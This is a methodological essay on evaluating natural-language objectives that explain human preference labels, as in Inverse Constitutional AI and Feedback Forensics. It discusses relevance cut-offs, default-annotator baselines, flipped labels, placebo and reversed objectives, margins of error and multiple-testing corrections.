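| "Select the response that…" | AlpacaEval accuracy (votes) | Chatbot Arena accuracy (votes) | PRISM accuracy (votes) |
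| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| presents ambiguous or non-committal language | 100% (1) | 30.4% (about 66) | 46.8% (about 970) |
| introduces ambiguity about the assistant's nature | 100% (1) | 33.0% (about 180) | 44.0% (about 1,050) |
| does not consider personal preferences | 100% (3) | 42.4% (about 87) | 50.5% (about 510) |

Findeis and colleagues grey out figures based on fewer than 50 comparisons, so they don't present these scores as findings. But a program that ranked objectives by accuracy alone would put all three at the top for AlpacaEval.

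The problem gets worse when the program searches for objectives and scores them on the same data. If a model writes a candidate to explain one comparison, and the candidate applies only to that comparison, its accuracy will usually be 100%.

Clifford and colleagues had this problem with their version of the original method, which chose 30 objectives by how much each improved a majority vote on the training data. With DeepSeek v3.1 Chat on AlpacaEval, the median objective applied to 0.4% of the 520 training comparisons, or about two of them, so the 10% limit can't have been in effect. Median accuracy on those comparisons was 100%. On 128 new comparisons, at least half of the objectives never applied, and median accuracy for the rest was 59.7%.

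Accuracy can also drop when objectives apply to many comparisons. On Chatbot Arena, with the same model, the median objective applied to 21.5% of the training comparisons, and median accuracy still fell from 70.9% to 57.9% on new ones. Choosing the best performers from a large pool favours objectives whose scores were raised by chance, even when each has plenty of votes, though a perfect score by chance is much less likely with 170 votes than with two.

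### Relevance cut-offs

A simple defence is to discard objectives with low relevance. The original algorithm discards those below 10%, while the repair procedure that Clifford and colleagues call ICAI+ sets the limit at 2% or 4%, depending on the model and dataset.

Requiring a minimum percentage of votes excludes objectives that apply to too few comparisons, but it doesn't guarantee enough votes to measure accuracy. Findeis and colleagues often built constitutions from just 65 AlpacaEval comparisons, where an objective needs seven votes to pass the 10% limit. An objective unrelated to the labels would match at least five of seven about 23% of the time. On the 7,490 PRISM comparisons, the same limit requires 749 votes. An objective with 700 votes there would be rejected even though its accuracy could be measured well, while one with seven votes on the small dataset would be accepted.

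In ICAI+, the annotator applies each new objective to at most 100 training comparisons, and the program starts checking relevance after 20 or 50 of them. The program discards objectives with an accuracy below 55% (60% in one configuration), but only after they have received more than four votes. With the 2% limit, an objective that receives two, three or four votes in 100 comparisons therefore passes without having to meet any minimum accuracy. The later selection step may still leave it out, but that step also uses training labels.

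ICAI+ seems to have made the training scores more realistic. In the AlpacaEval case where the median objective had applied to two comparisons, the 4% minimum and the rewriting raised median relevance to 6.2%, or about 32 comparisons. A 10% minimum would have removed more than half of these objectives. Their median accuracy was 61.9% in training and 56.9% on new comparisons, a drop of 5 points, compared with 40 before. Individually, they were no more accurate on new comparisons than the old objectives, whose median was 59.7%.

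*Feedback Forensics* applies no cut-off to its 40 traits, since multiplying by relevance already pushes the scores of rare traits towards zero. On its Chatbot Arena data, requiring a minimum relevance of 10% would remove 14 of the 40 traits. A 4% minimum would remove six, and a 2% minimum about four, with two more right on the boundary.

| Lowest relevance allowed | Examples of Arena traits it would discard |
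| --- | --- |
| 10% | refusing to answer, containing less harmful information, agreeing with a user who is wrong, humour, references to sources |
| 4% | emojis, conclusions without full reasoning |
| 2% | offensiveness, inappropriate language, suggesting illegal activities |

Each limit also discards the traits in the rows below it. The 10% limit removes five of the six traits that Findeis and colleagues list under safety and harm, leaving only "includes more ethical considerations". Most people's questions in the Arena data don't give a chatbot an occasion to refuse or to say something harmful. But in the 7% of comparisons where the responses differed in how much they refused, voters chose the one that refused less about 87% of the time. An analyst who applied the original cut-off to this dataset would miss that result.

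Findeis and colleagues note that social and cultural biases often affect only small parts of a dataset, and that finding them would mean looking beyond the top-ranked objectives to ones that predict particular subsets well. Their bias study partly did this. They first tested 400 candidates on 1,000 comparisons, then picked out suspicious ones by hand, including some that rarely applied, and retested those on more than 13,000 comparisons. This handles rare objectives better than a cut-off does, but it needs a lot of data. Getting 50 votes on an objective that applies to 1% of comparisons takes about 5,000 comparisons.

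### Removing the testing and filtering steps

The strongest evidence that this part of the method matters is an ablation in which Findeis and colleagues replaced testing and filtering with a random draw from the clustered objectives. They ran each version six times on four datasets, three of them artificial. The first used arbitrary preferences, such as cats over dogs and green over blue. The second favoured truthful, helpful and polite answers, and the third was the second with its labels reversed. The fourth was AlpacaEval, also with reversed labels.

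| Dataset | Full method | Without testing and filtering | Lowest result in any other ablation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arbitrary preferences | 86.7% | 51.7% | 80.0% |
| Truthful, helpful, polite | 92.2% | 69.4% | 89.4% |
| Truthful, helpful, polite, reversed | 84.4% | 31.1% | 62.8% |
| AlpacaEval, reversed | 66.4% | 40.8% | 65.9% |

Removing testing and filtering lowered average reconstruction accuracy by 23 to 53 points, while the other ablations, such as writing candidates with a single prompt or keeping duplicates, lowered it by at most 22. Results on the artificial datasets varied widely between runs, but the drops are too consistent to be explained by chance on one dataset. Accuracy on the two reversed datasets fell well below 50%, probably because a random handful of objectives left the model to rely on its usual preferences, which were the opposite of the labels.

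The experiment removed the 10% limit together with the test votes, the rule against unhelpful objectives and the ranking, so it can't isolate the limit's effect. That effect was probably small. On a dataset of 30 comparisons, the limit excludes only objectives with one or two votes, whose surplus can't exceed two. Each artificial dataset was generated from three rules with ten comparisons each, so an objective that captured one of those rules could reach a surplus of about ten and would outrank the rare ones anyway. The limit makes a difference only when there aren't enough good, broad objectives to fill the constitution.

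### When the annotator decides what is relevant

Every figure so far relies on the annotator's "None" votes being correct. But models often disagree about when an objective applies, so relevance depends on the annotator as well as on the objective and the dataset. A cautious annotator may vote "None" unless the difference is obvious, and raters are likely to have reacted most consistently to obvious differences.

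Suppose we have 1,000 comparisons. In 300 of them, one response is much more concise than the other, and raters choose it 80% of the time. In another 500, one response is slightly more concise, and raters choose it 55% of the time. In the remaining 200, the two responses are equally concise.

| Annotator | Votes | Relevance | Accuracy | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Votes only on obvious differences | 300 | 30% | 80% | 0.18 |
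| Votes on slight differences too | 800 | 80% | 64% | 0.23 |

The raters' behaviour is the same in both rows, but accuracy differs by almost 16 points. Strength changes less because votes barely better than chance add nearly as many mismatches as matches. If raters had been indifferent to slight differences, strength would have been 0.18 for both annotators, while accuracy would still have fallen from 80% to 61%. Strength is therefore safer for comparing two studies whose prompts differ in how strongly they push the annotator to vote.

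Discarding objectives that apply to few comparisons isn't always safe, though. *Inverse Constitutional AI* and *Feedback Forensics*, both by Findeis and colleagues, tested "uses more formal language" on PRISM. In the earlier study, *Inverse Constitutional AI*, with GPT-4o-mini as the annotator, the objective applied to 5.4% of comparisons and had an accuracy of 61.9%. In the later one, with Gemini-2.5-Flash and a different prompt, it applied to 59% and had an accuracy of about 64.5% (calculated from a kappa of 0.29). Accuracy hardly changed, but strength rose from 0.01 to 0.17. The 10% limit would have discarded the objective in the earlier study, even though it was the second most encouraged trait in the dataset in the later one.

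GPT-4o-mini seems to have answered "None" on a great many comparisons where raters favoured the more formal response. If it had simply kept the obvious cases, its accuracy would have been higher. Relevance was far more stable for the numbered-list objective, at 17.7% in one study and 16% in the other, presumably because a model can see whether a list is there but has to decide how large a difference in formality counts. A low relevance score for an objective like formality is a reason to read some of the "None" comparisons before discarding the objective.

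## Separating the objective from the annotator's own preferences

An annotator can match preference labels without using the objective. Developers train chatbots on labels similar to those under study, so a language model that picks whichever response it prefers will often pick the one the human rater chose. Suppose an annotator receives the objective "select the more concise response", ignores it and votes for the response that seems more useful. If those votes match 65% of the labels, concision will look like a fairly good explanation even though the annotator didn't consider it.

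### The default annotator as a control

Findeis and colleagues control for the annotator's own preferences with a default annotator, which is the same model with no objective. The gain is the accuracy with the objective minus the default annotator's accuracy, and it measures what the objective added. Similarly, *PReMISE* (2026), a framework for auditing language models that grade text, treats one model with two different sets of grading criteria as two evaluators.

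With the default prompt, GPT-4o has to rank responses from a human perspective. This is a demanding baseline because the model can use everything it has learned about what people like. But the default and constitution prompts differ in wording, which may account for some of the gain or loss. One could avoid this by using the same prompt for both and replacing the objective with "select the better response" in the baseline, though Findeis and colleagues didn't try this.

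The gain also hides how often the two annotators chose differently. Let $d$ be the share of comparisons on which they did, and $q$ the share of those on which the vote with the objective matched the label. Where they chose the same response, their scores cancel out. Where they differed, exactly one of them was right, so

$$\text{gain} = dq - d(1-q) = d(2q-1)$$

Suppose that, out of 1,000 comparisons, the annotator matches 650 labels with the objective and 640 without it.

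| Comparisons with different choices | Right with the objective | Right by default | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 25 | 15 | 1 point |
| 400 | 205 | 195 | 1 point |

If only 40 choices differ, the objective barely changed the model's behaviour, and almost all of the 65% would have been there without it. If 400 differ, the annotator was applying a different rule that happened to work about as well. Findeis and colleagues report only total scores, so counting the differing choices is another suggestion, but it needs no further annotation once both sets of choices exist.

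For a single objective, the default annotator's accuracy should be measured only on the comparisons where the objective applied. *Inverse Constitutional AI* doesn't report this figure in its bias study. GPT-4o-mini's votes for numbered lists matched 73.4% of the relevant AlpacaEval labels, but the same model might have matched nearly as many of those labels with no objective. A similar score wouldn't mean the model had ignored the objective, since it is easy to see which response has a list. The model's own preferences are a greater concern when the objective leaves more to its judgement.

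### Vague objectives

The objective "Select the better response" would score exactly as well as the default annotator, because it gives the model the same task. Real objectives can be almost as vague. In one that Clifford and colleagues obtained with their repair step, the annotator is to choose the response that "conveys information accurately and completely", with neither too many words nor too little detail. Almost nobody would disagree with this, and the model still has to decide what counts as too many words.

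Such an objective applies to most comparisons and will probably be fairly accurate, so measuring relevance and accuracy can't reveal the problem. Clifford and colleagues acknowledge that a model can fill in missing criteria from its own preferences, and that some of the accuracy is then due to the model. But they don't report a default annotator's score. On 128 held-out AlpacaEval comparisons, GPT-4o matched 64.1% of the labels with a constitution from the original method and 68.0% with one from the repaired method. Findeis and colleagues found that GPT-4o matched 72.6% of AlpacaEval labels with no constitution. The two experiments used different prompts and test sets, so the comparison is inconclusive, but it's possible that the constitutions added nothing.

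### Artificial labels with known rules

Findeis and colleagues first tested the control on the three artificial datasets from their ablation, each with 30 comparisons. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the short texts, and the two in each pair differ in one main respect. In the dataset that favours truthful, helpful and polite answers, for example, some pairs contrast an eager reply to "Can you help me?" with a grudging one. In the flipped version, the grudging reply is the preferred one.

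GPT-3.5-Turbo also wrote and applied the constitutions. These are averages over six runs.

| Rules behind the labels | Default annotator | With a constitution | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arbitrary | 37.8% | 86.7% | +48.9 points |
| Shared by the model | 100% | 92.2% | −7.8 points |
| Opposed to the model's preferences | 0% | 84.4% | +84.4 points |

The default annotator matched every label on the shared rules, so a constitution could only lower its accuracy. When the labels were flipped, it matched none of them, and the constitution led the same model to choose the rude, useless or false answer most of the time.

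The default annotator scored 37.8% on the arbitrary rules, below the 50% one might expect. Each rule covers ten similar pairs, so even a slight preference for dogs over cats could make it wrong on most of those ten. PairRM, a reward model that also had not seen this data, scored 73.3%. Using 50% as the baseline is therefore risky even when the labels seem unrelated to the model's preferences.

The paper gives "prefer green over blue" as one of the arbitrary rules, but the best constitution for this dataset, which reproduced 29 of the 30 labels, contains two rules favouring blue and none favouring green. The labels presumably favoured blue, and the paper's description reversed the colours.

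These results show that the control works, but the task was easy. The differences between the texts were obvious, and Findeis and colleagues tested each constitution on the same 30 comparisons they had used to write it.

### AlpacaEval with original and flipped labels

AlpacaEval is harder because its responses differ in many ways at once. Findeis and colleagues used the majority choice of AlpacaEval's four raters as the label, broke ties at random, and made a second version with every label flipped. In each of six runs, GPT-4o wrote a constitution from 65 comparisons, then GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo each applied it to 65 other comparisons. Findeis and colleagues repeated the experiment for the flipped labels with all 648 comparisons, using half to write the constitution and half to test it.

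| Labels | Test comparisons | Annotator | Default | With a constitution | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 65 | GPT-4o | 72.6% | 68.5% | −4.1 points |
| Original | 65 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 64.9% | 67.4% | +2.6 points |
| Flipped | 65 | GPT-4o | 26.9% | 66.4% | +39.5 points |
| Flipped | 65 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 35.9% | 39.5% | +3.6 points |
| Flipped | 324 | GPT-4o | 33.8% | 61.5% | +27.7 points |
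| Flipped | 324 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45.8% | 54.2% | +8.4 points |

The constitutions made little difference with the original labels, but this doesn't refute the objectives in them. Suppose that raters chose the more concise response, and that the model learned the same preference from similar raters. The default annotator would then already favour concise responses, so telling it to do so would produce no gain, even though conciseness was the true reason for the labels.

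An annotator's agreement with preference labels doesn't by itself support the objectives in its prompt. Findeis and colleagues print three of the constitutions for the original labels, and two of them, including the best, begin with "Select the response that includes redundant information". With the best constitution, the annotator matched 72.3% of the labels. But when GPT-4o-mini voted on a nearly identical objective across all 648 comparisons, it judged the objective to apply to 7.3% of them, and its votes matched the labels in only 44.7% of those. The redundancy rule therefore can't have produced the 72.3% agreement, which must have come mostly from the other four rules or from the model's own preferences.

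With flipped labels, GPT-4o's own preferences lower its score, so they can't explain a score of 66.4%. The model must have followed instructions that went against its default preferences. The six runs varied from 53.9% to 72.3%, but even the lowest was about twice the default score.

This is evidence about the annotator and the method, not about the objectives that explain the original labels. Findeis and colleagues wrote new constitutions for the flipped data. Applying an old constitution to flipped labels would add no information, because the annotator's choices would stay the same and a score of 68% would become 32%.

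### Gains that come from confusion or contrariness

An objective can also produce a gain on flipped labels just by confusing the annotator. If GPT-4o's default score is 27% and an irrelevant instruction makes it choose at random, its score rises to 50%, a gain of 23 points.

Something like this seems to have happened in the ablation where the constitutions were filled with untested rules. Accuracy moved from the default annotator's score towards 50% on all four datasets. On flipped AlpacaEval, for example, the annotator with untested rules scored almost 14 points above the default annotator but still below 50%. A convincing result on flipped labels therefore has to beat both the default annotator and 50%. GPT-4o with tested rules beat both by a good margin.

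But GPT-4o might also have inferred that it should choose the worse response. The constitutions for flipped labels contain rules such as "Select the response that contains incorrect or nonsensical logic". Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few such rules may bring out an "opposite persona", which goes against the model's usual preferences even where no rule applies. If so, the rules act like a vague objective, except that the model reverses its own preferences instead of following them.

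The simplest baseline supports this suspicion. Findeis and colleagues reversed every choice the default annotator made. With GPT-4o, the reversed choices matched 72.3% of the flipped labels, compared with 66.4% for the constitutions. A single rule, "choose whichever response you like less", would probably do about as well as the detailed list. Keeping near-duplicate rules in the constitutions raised accuracy from 66.4% to 70.0%, as expected if repetition strengthened the persona, though a difference this small could be chance.

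Reversing the default annotator is useful only when the labels are nearly the opposite of its preferences. The reversed annotator matched 28% of the original labels. Most real datasets fall between matching the default annotator's preferences and opposing them, and on those datasets neither version can adapt to what the raters wanted.

### GPT-3.5-Turbo and flipped labels

With the same constitutions as GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 39.5% on the small flipped test set, below chance and only slightly above its default score. On the larger flipped set it scored 54.2%, about what it would have scored by reversing its default choices. Someone using only GPT-3.5-Turbo might have concluded that the constitutions were bad, even though GPT-4o could reconstruct two-thirds of the labels with them.

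GPT-3.5-Turbo readily chose bad answers on the artificial data, so a general refusal to choose them doesn't explain the failure. It probably did worse on real responses because they are longer and differ in subtler ways, which makes an unfamiliar rule harder to apply.

Findeis and colleagues then gave one flipped-label constitution, the best on its training data, to two Claude models.

| Annotator | Default | With the constitution | Gain |
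| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 70.0% | +43.9 points |
| Claude-3-Opus | 24.2% | 58.9% | +34.6 points |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 36.9% | 59.7% | +22.7 points |

The Claude models ended up with almost the same score, but Opus started much lower, so the constitution changed its choices more. GPT-4o wrote the constitution and also did best with it, perhaps because it applied its own wording more accurately. Before testing an objective that might conflict with the annotator's own preferences, it makes sense to check that the annotator can follow such objectives at all, for example by using flipped labels.

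### Reward models and principles written on the spot

Findeis and colleagues also tested whether a model could do as well with principles that didn't come from the data. They adapted PopAlign, which asks the model to write down what makes a good and a bad response before it chooses. GPT-4o wrote sensible principles about accuracy, relevance and clarity, but matched 69.0% of the original AlpacaEval labels and 30.2% of the flipped ones, close to its default scores. It had no access to the labels, so the principles could only reflect its existing preferences. If a model can state good principles and choose in line with them, that doesn't show that the principles explain a particular dataset.

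A reward model can learn from the labels. Before further training, PairRM, a small reward model with 400 million parameters, behaved much like a default annotator, agreeing with 64.6% of the original labels and 35.4% of the flipped ones. Training it on the same 65 comparisons GPT-4o had used, with ten set aside to choose the best version, raised agreement to 69.2% and 38.5%. On the larger flipped dataset, the trained version agreed with 50% of the labels.

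The constitutions clearly did better than PairRM on flipped labels, but the test was hard for PairRM because a few dozen examples had to override its earlier training. Findeis and colleagues also note that PairRM was sensitive to training settings, and they expect that a reward model trained on plenty of data might beat their method. Such a model's accuracy would be a useful estimate of how predictable the labels are.

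### Groups of people who want different things

Flipped labels are artificial, since few people prefer nonsensical responses. Datasets from people with different preferences are a more realistic test, because the default annotator's preferences can't match everyone's.

Findeis and colleagues wrote constitutions for two groups of PRISM raters, each born in a different region. They based Group A's constitution on 30 comparisons in which raters chose a response from the model Mistral-7b, and Group B's on 80 in which raters rejected a response from Llama-2-7b. GPT-4o applied each constitution to both sets of comparisons.

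| Labels | Default | Group A's constitution | Group B's constitution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 58.3% | 77.2% | 50.0% |
| Group B | 57.1% | 37.9% | 61.5% |

Group A's constitutions mostly asked for concise answers, while Group B's often asked for more detail. When GPT-4o used Group A's constitution to predict Group B's labels, it scored 19 points below its default. This would not have happened if it had ignored the constitution, so the low scores are the most informative here.

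The gains are harder to interpret because Findeis and colleagues tested each constitution on the comparisons they had used to write it. All of Group A's labels also favour Mistral-7b, so the group's constitution may partly describe that chatbot's style. They found a similar pattern for two individual Chatbot Arena users, but with only 12 and 9 comparisons. The users' own constitutions improved on the default by about one comparison for the first user and half a comparison for the second, averaged over six runs.

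A larger experiment used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. In the helpfulness data, raters chose the more helpful response to ordinary requests. In the harmlessness data, they chose the less harmful response to prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. Findeis and colleagues wrote constitutions from 100 comparisons of each kind and tested them on 1,000 others. They used GPT-4o-mini in every role and ran the experiment three times.

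Each constitution beat the default annotator on its own kind of data and transferred poorly to the other. The harmlessness constitutions all contained rules against promoting illegal acts, and the helpfulness ones often had rules about using a helpful tone and engaging the user. These results are better evidence than the group results because the test sets were separate and much larger. They also show a gain on preferences that real people hold. But the two datasets differ in their prompts as well as their preferences, so some of the poor transfer may be only because rules about illegal acts are mostly irrelevant to ordinary requests.

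### Telling the model to ignore its own opinion

One remedy is to forbid the annotator to use its own preferences. Findeis and colleagues did this in the prompt for their user and group experiments, but they didn't compare that prompt with their milder one on the same data, so the effect of the stricter wording is unknown.

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, tested how well models obey a similar ban. They told models which of two responses was better on each of five criteria. The models could name a winner only if no criterion favoured the other response, and the prompt explicitly ruled out going by the majority of criteria. Six open-weight models with reasoning turned off correctly handled every case in which the criteria didn't conflict. When the criteria did conflict, the models still named a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 cases, depending on the model. In 577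 cases a model chose the same response after the researchers swapped the order of the two responses, and all of those choices followed the forbidden majority rule.

With reasoning turned on, models almost always followed the rule against naming a winner when the criteria conflict. Three models broke it only twice in 9,720 judgements. But on real text, in MultiPref comparisons where four raters agreed that the criteria conflicted, the reasoning model GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 cases. It may not have been disobeying, because it may have judged the individual criteria differently from the raters and seen no conflict. Even when a ban stops a model from adding an extra rule, the model's preferences can still affect how it reads a word like "helpful".

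### Placebo objectives

A placebo objective would separate the effect of an objective's content from the effect of giving the annotator any instruction. It would look like a real objective but contain no information about the raters. The constitutions made of untested rules come close, but a model wrote those rules after seeing the labels, so they still contain some such information. The other group's constitution isn't a clean placebo either, since it may describe preferences opposite to the ones under test.

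One could make a better placebo by assigning the training labels at random, writing a constitution from them with the full procedure, and testing it on the real labels. The placebo would have the same length and style as the real constitution, so the difference between their scores would show what the real labels contributed. Neither Findeis and colleagues nor Clifford and colleagues report such a test.

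For a single objective, a placebo might be "select the response in which a larger share of words begin with B". It should use the share rather than the number of such words, because the number depends on length, which raters care about. The annotator's votes under this objective should match about half the labels. If they match 60%, the annotator is probably using its own preferences.

Even if a placebo passes this check, the annotator's own preferences may still affect its labels for other objectives. An annotator might follow a precise rule about letters but fall back on its own preferences when the objective is "select the more thoughtful response". The placebo should therefore be about as vague as the objective it checks, but vague objectives unrelated to quality are difficult to write.

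### Reversed objectives

One can also give the annotator the opposite objective. If it votes for A under "select the more concise response", it should vote for B under "select the less concise response". An annotator that ignores the objective will vote for A both times.

Suppose the annotator follows the objective in a share $f$ of comparisons, where its votes have accuracy $u$, and otherwise votes by its own preferences, with accuracy $p$. If reversing the objective changes only the votes that follow it, the accuracies are

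$$a = fu + (1-f)p, \qquad a_{\text{rev}} = f(1-u) + (1-f)p$$

and their sum is

$$a + a_{\text{rev}} = 1 + (1-f)(2p-1)$$

If the annotator always follows the objective it is given, its accuracies with the objective and with the reversed objective add up to 100%. If its own preferences match more than half the labels, any votes based on them push the sum above 100%. For example, suppose the annotator scores 68% with an objective, 44% with its reverse and 70% by default. The sum is 112%, so $1-f$, the fraction of votes in which the annotator ignored the objective, is $0.12/(2 \times 0.7 - 1)$, or about 0.3. This calculation is a suggestion and only a rough guide, since a model may find one direction easier to follow than the other.

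Findeis and colleagues' bias study contains two nearly opposite objectives, although they didn't run this as a control. These are the accuracies of GPT-4o-mini's votes.

| Dataset | "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" | "is more concise and structured" | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena | 57.1% | 42.9% | 100.0% |
| PRISM | 57.7% | 42.7% | 100.4% |
| AlpacaEval | 52.2% | 47.4% | 99.6% |

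The sums are very close to 100%, which suggests that GPT-4o-mini's own preferences had little influence on its votes about length. On Chatbot Arena and PRISM, both objectives applied to at least 94% of comparisons, so the votes cover nearly the same data. The check would be less reliable on AlpacaEval, where one objective applied to 80% of comparisons and the other to 99%. The model may also have voted on both objectives in the same reply and kept its answers consistent, so a proper test should use separate requests.

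Length is an easy case, and Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, found much worse results for medical criteria. They had Qwen2.5-7B judge whether chatbot answers met a criterion, then reversed the criterion and asked again. The verdict changed for only 16.8% of answers from one chatbot and 32.2% from another. In a related test, they kept the criterion fixed and compared an answer written to meet it with one written to violate it. The verdict differed in 37.7% of 493 pairs.

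These figures probably overstate the problem for the annotators used in this field. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model, and it judged one answer at a time instead of comparing two. Another small model wrote the reversed criteria, and although the researchers checked them by hand, some may not have been exact opposites. For example, an answer that gives no dose fails both "states the correct dose" and "states an incorrect dose", so a model can be right to give the same verdict on both. Even so, the results are bad enough that nobody should assume a model will respond to a reversed criterion.

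*Multi-Crit* (2025), a benchmark for models that judge responses to prompts with images, does not need reversed criteria. It includes 782 pairs of criteria on which people preferred different responses to the same prompt, and a model gets credit only if it chooses correctly on both. A model that always picked its overall favourite would get no credit. The same design would work for text annotators, using comparisons where people find one response more concise and the other more detailed.

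Each of these checks also needs a measure of how much the votes vary when the same model repeats the same task. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) tested whether reversing the numbers on a grading scale, while keeping the meaning of each grade, changed models' judgements. It used a second run of the same model as its baseline, so that ordinary variation wouldn't count as an effect. Tests that reverse the objective need the same kind of baseline, since Clifford and colleagues found that about a fifth of votes changed when a model applied the same objective twice.

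## Sampling error and disagreement among raters

Even if an annotator applies an objective perfectly, the objective's accuracy is hard to interpret without its margin of error and the highest accuracy any objective could reach. The margin of error is needed because researchers test an objective on a limited sample of comparisons, and some of its matches with the human labels are luck. The highest possible accuracy is below 100% because raters disagree with one another.

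### Margins of error

If an objective's votes match a share $a$ of $n$ labels, the 95% interval around its accuracy is roughly

$$a \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

About 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the accuracy the objective would have on an unlimited supply of similar comparisons. Halving the margin takes four times as many votes. For an accuracy of 66%, the margins are:

| Votes | Margin of error | 95% interval |
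| --- | --- | --- |
| 65 | ±11.5 points | 54.5% to 77.5% |
| 324 | ±5.2 points | 60.8% to 71.2% |
| 648 | ±3.6 points | 62.4% to 69.6% |
| 10,000 | ±0.9 points | 65.1% to 66.9% |

For a single objective, $n$ is the number of votes, not the size of the dataset. An objective that applies to 10% of AlpacaEval's 648 comparisons gets about 65 votes, so its margin is still ±11.5 points.

In the AlpacaEval experiment by Findeis and colleagues, the scores from GPT-4o's six runs on flipped labels, each tested on 65 comparisons, spanned 18 points. Scores on six random samples of 65 would typically span about 15 points even if every constitution were equally good, so the best run's constitution may be no better than the worst run's. The drop from 66% to 61% on the larger test set could also be due to chance.

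The formula breaks down for very small counts. If an objective matches three labels out of three, the formula gives 100% with no margin of error, although an objective unrelated to the labels would match all three one time in eight. An exact method finds the lowest true accuracy at which three straight matches would happen at least 2.5% of the time. That accuracy is 29%, so the interval runs from 29% to 100%.

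### Bootstrap intervals

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis et al.) calculates the intervals for strength by bootstrapping. A program draws comparisons at random from the dataset, putting each one back, until the new sample is as large as the original. Some comparisons appear more than once and others not at all. The program then calculates strength on the new sample. In this paper, it repeats the process 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results usually serves as the interval.

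On the Chatbot Arena data, structured formatting had a strength of 0.17 (interval 0.16 to 0.19) and verbosity had a strength of 0.16 (interval 0.14 to 0.18). The intervals overlap, so the data doesn't settle whether voters encouraged formatting or verbosity more.

A short formula gives nearly the same intervals. With relevance $r$ and strength $s$, the margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{r-s^2}{n}}$$

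For verbosity, this is ±0.019, which agrees with the published interval.

These intervals cover only the uncertainty from which comparisons ended up in the dataset. They exclude the choice of annotator, which moved one chatbot's strength for casual language from 0.03 to 0.63. Resampling single votes also treats every comparison as independent, although one person may have labelled many of them. If 20 raters label 50 comparisons each, and results from the same rater have a correlation of 0.05, the 1,000 comparisons carry about as much information as 290 independent ones. Resampling whole raters instead of single votes would account for this.

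### Significance tests

Findeis and colleagues also apply a one-tailed binomial test to each trait. For a trait with positive strength, they calculate the probability that an annotator with a 50% chance of matching each label would get at least the observed number of matches. For a trait with negative strength, they calculate the probability of getting at most that number. The result counts as significant if the probability is below 5%.

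With 65 votes, an objective needs 40 matches, or 62%, to pass. An accuracy of 66% means 43 matches, which an objective unrelated to the labels would reach about once in 150 attempts.

A trait unrelated to human preferences has a 5% chance of passing the test in each direction, so choosing the direction after seeing the result raises its chance of passing to about 10%. With 10,000 comparisons this hardly matters, because most of the reported effects are far from the threshold.

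A statistically significant effect can still be tiny. In the Arena data, ending a response with a follow-up question had a strength of −0.03, with an interval from −0.04 to −0.02. Voters' slight dislike of these questions is unlikely to be due to chance, but a rule against them would correctly predict only 51.5% of the labels if a coin flip decided the pairs where the rule didn't apply.

The test also compares accuracy with 50%, but comparing it with the default annotator's accuracy is often more useful. If the two sets of choices differ on a share $d$ of comparisons and the gain in accuracy is $g$, the margin of error for the gain is about $1.96\sqrt{(d-g^2)/n}$. On 1,000 comparisons, a gain of one point has a margin of ±1.2 points if 40 choices differ and ±3.9 points if 400 do, so neither result would show that the objective helped.

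### Testing many candidates

A test at the 5% significance level passes, on average, one worthless objective in 20. This is a small risk for a researcher testing one hypothesis, but the automatic methods produce hundreds of candidates. Clifford and colleagues used the original method to generate 400 candidates per dataset, which clustering then reduced to 100. If 400 candidates were all worthless, about 20 would pass, and a researcher who saw only those 20 could mistake them for a detailed account of the raters' preferences.

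The highest scores are even more misleading. If 100 worthless objectives each got 65 votes, the best would score about 66% on average, and the best of 400 would score about 68%. These figures assume that the objectives' votes are independent. They would be lower if some objectives were near-duplicates, because there would be fewer separate chances at a high score.

The Bonferroni correction, which Findeis and colleagues use, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The threshold for each test is 0.125% with 40 traits and 0.0125% with 400 candidates. The correction keeps the chance that any worthless candidate passes to at most 5%.

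| Number of objectives tested | Accuracy needed with 65 votes | Accuracy needed with 648 votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 62% | 53% |
| 40 | 71% | 56% |
| 400 | 74% | 57% |

The correction makes real effects easy to miss in small samples. An objective with a true accuracy of 60% would pass the 400-candidate threshold only about 2% of the time with 65 votes, but more than 90% of the time with 648. Failing the corrected test on a small dataset is therefore very weak evidence against an objective.

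It can also be unclear how many tests to count. Findeis and colleagues chose their 40 traits partly because the traits had performed well in earlier experiments with the toolkit. A correction for 40 tests leaves out any traits that were tested and dropped. The strongest Arena results would survive a correction for thousands of tests, but a borderline result might not.

### Fresh comparisons

When a language model writes an objective to explain a label it has seen, it produces one that fits out of a vast number of possible sentences, so nobody can count how many objectives were implicitly tested. Selecting the best performers then inflates the training scores further. For the objectives that Clifford and colleagues selected with DeepSeek v3.1 Chat on AlpacaEval, average accuracy fell from 88.0% in training to 59.4% on new comparisons.

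Testing the objectives on comparisons that weren't used to write or select them solves this problem. Luck in the training data doesn't carry over to the new comparisons, so the ordinary interval and test are valid again, and the correction only has to count the objectives that reach this stage. If ten finalists are each tested on 65 new votes, an objective must match at least 44 to pass. Correcting for all 400 candidates would raise that threshold to 48.

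If a researcher rewrites an objective after seeing which of the new comparisons it predicted incorrectly, those comparisons become training data, and the new version needs to be tested on another set.

### How often raters agree

A larger sample narrows the margin of error, but it doesn't make raters agree. If two people choose different responses in the same comparison, an objective can match only one of their choices.

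The *AlpacaEval* documentation gives a human agreement rate of 65.7%. This is how often one rater's choice matches the majority of the other three, averaged over all four raters, not how often two raters agree. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), whose evaluation set AlpacaEval adapted, also measured agreement against the majority of three people.

A GPT-4 annotator scored 69.2% on AlpacaEval's measure, higher than the human raters. A model can score higher than a person by consistently picking the popular response, because a single person's choices include that person's lapses and quirks. The higher score therefore doesn't show a better understanding of people's preferences.

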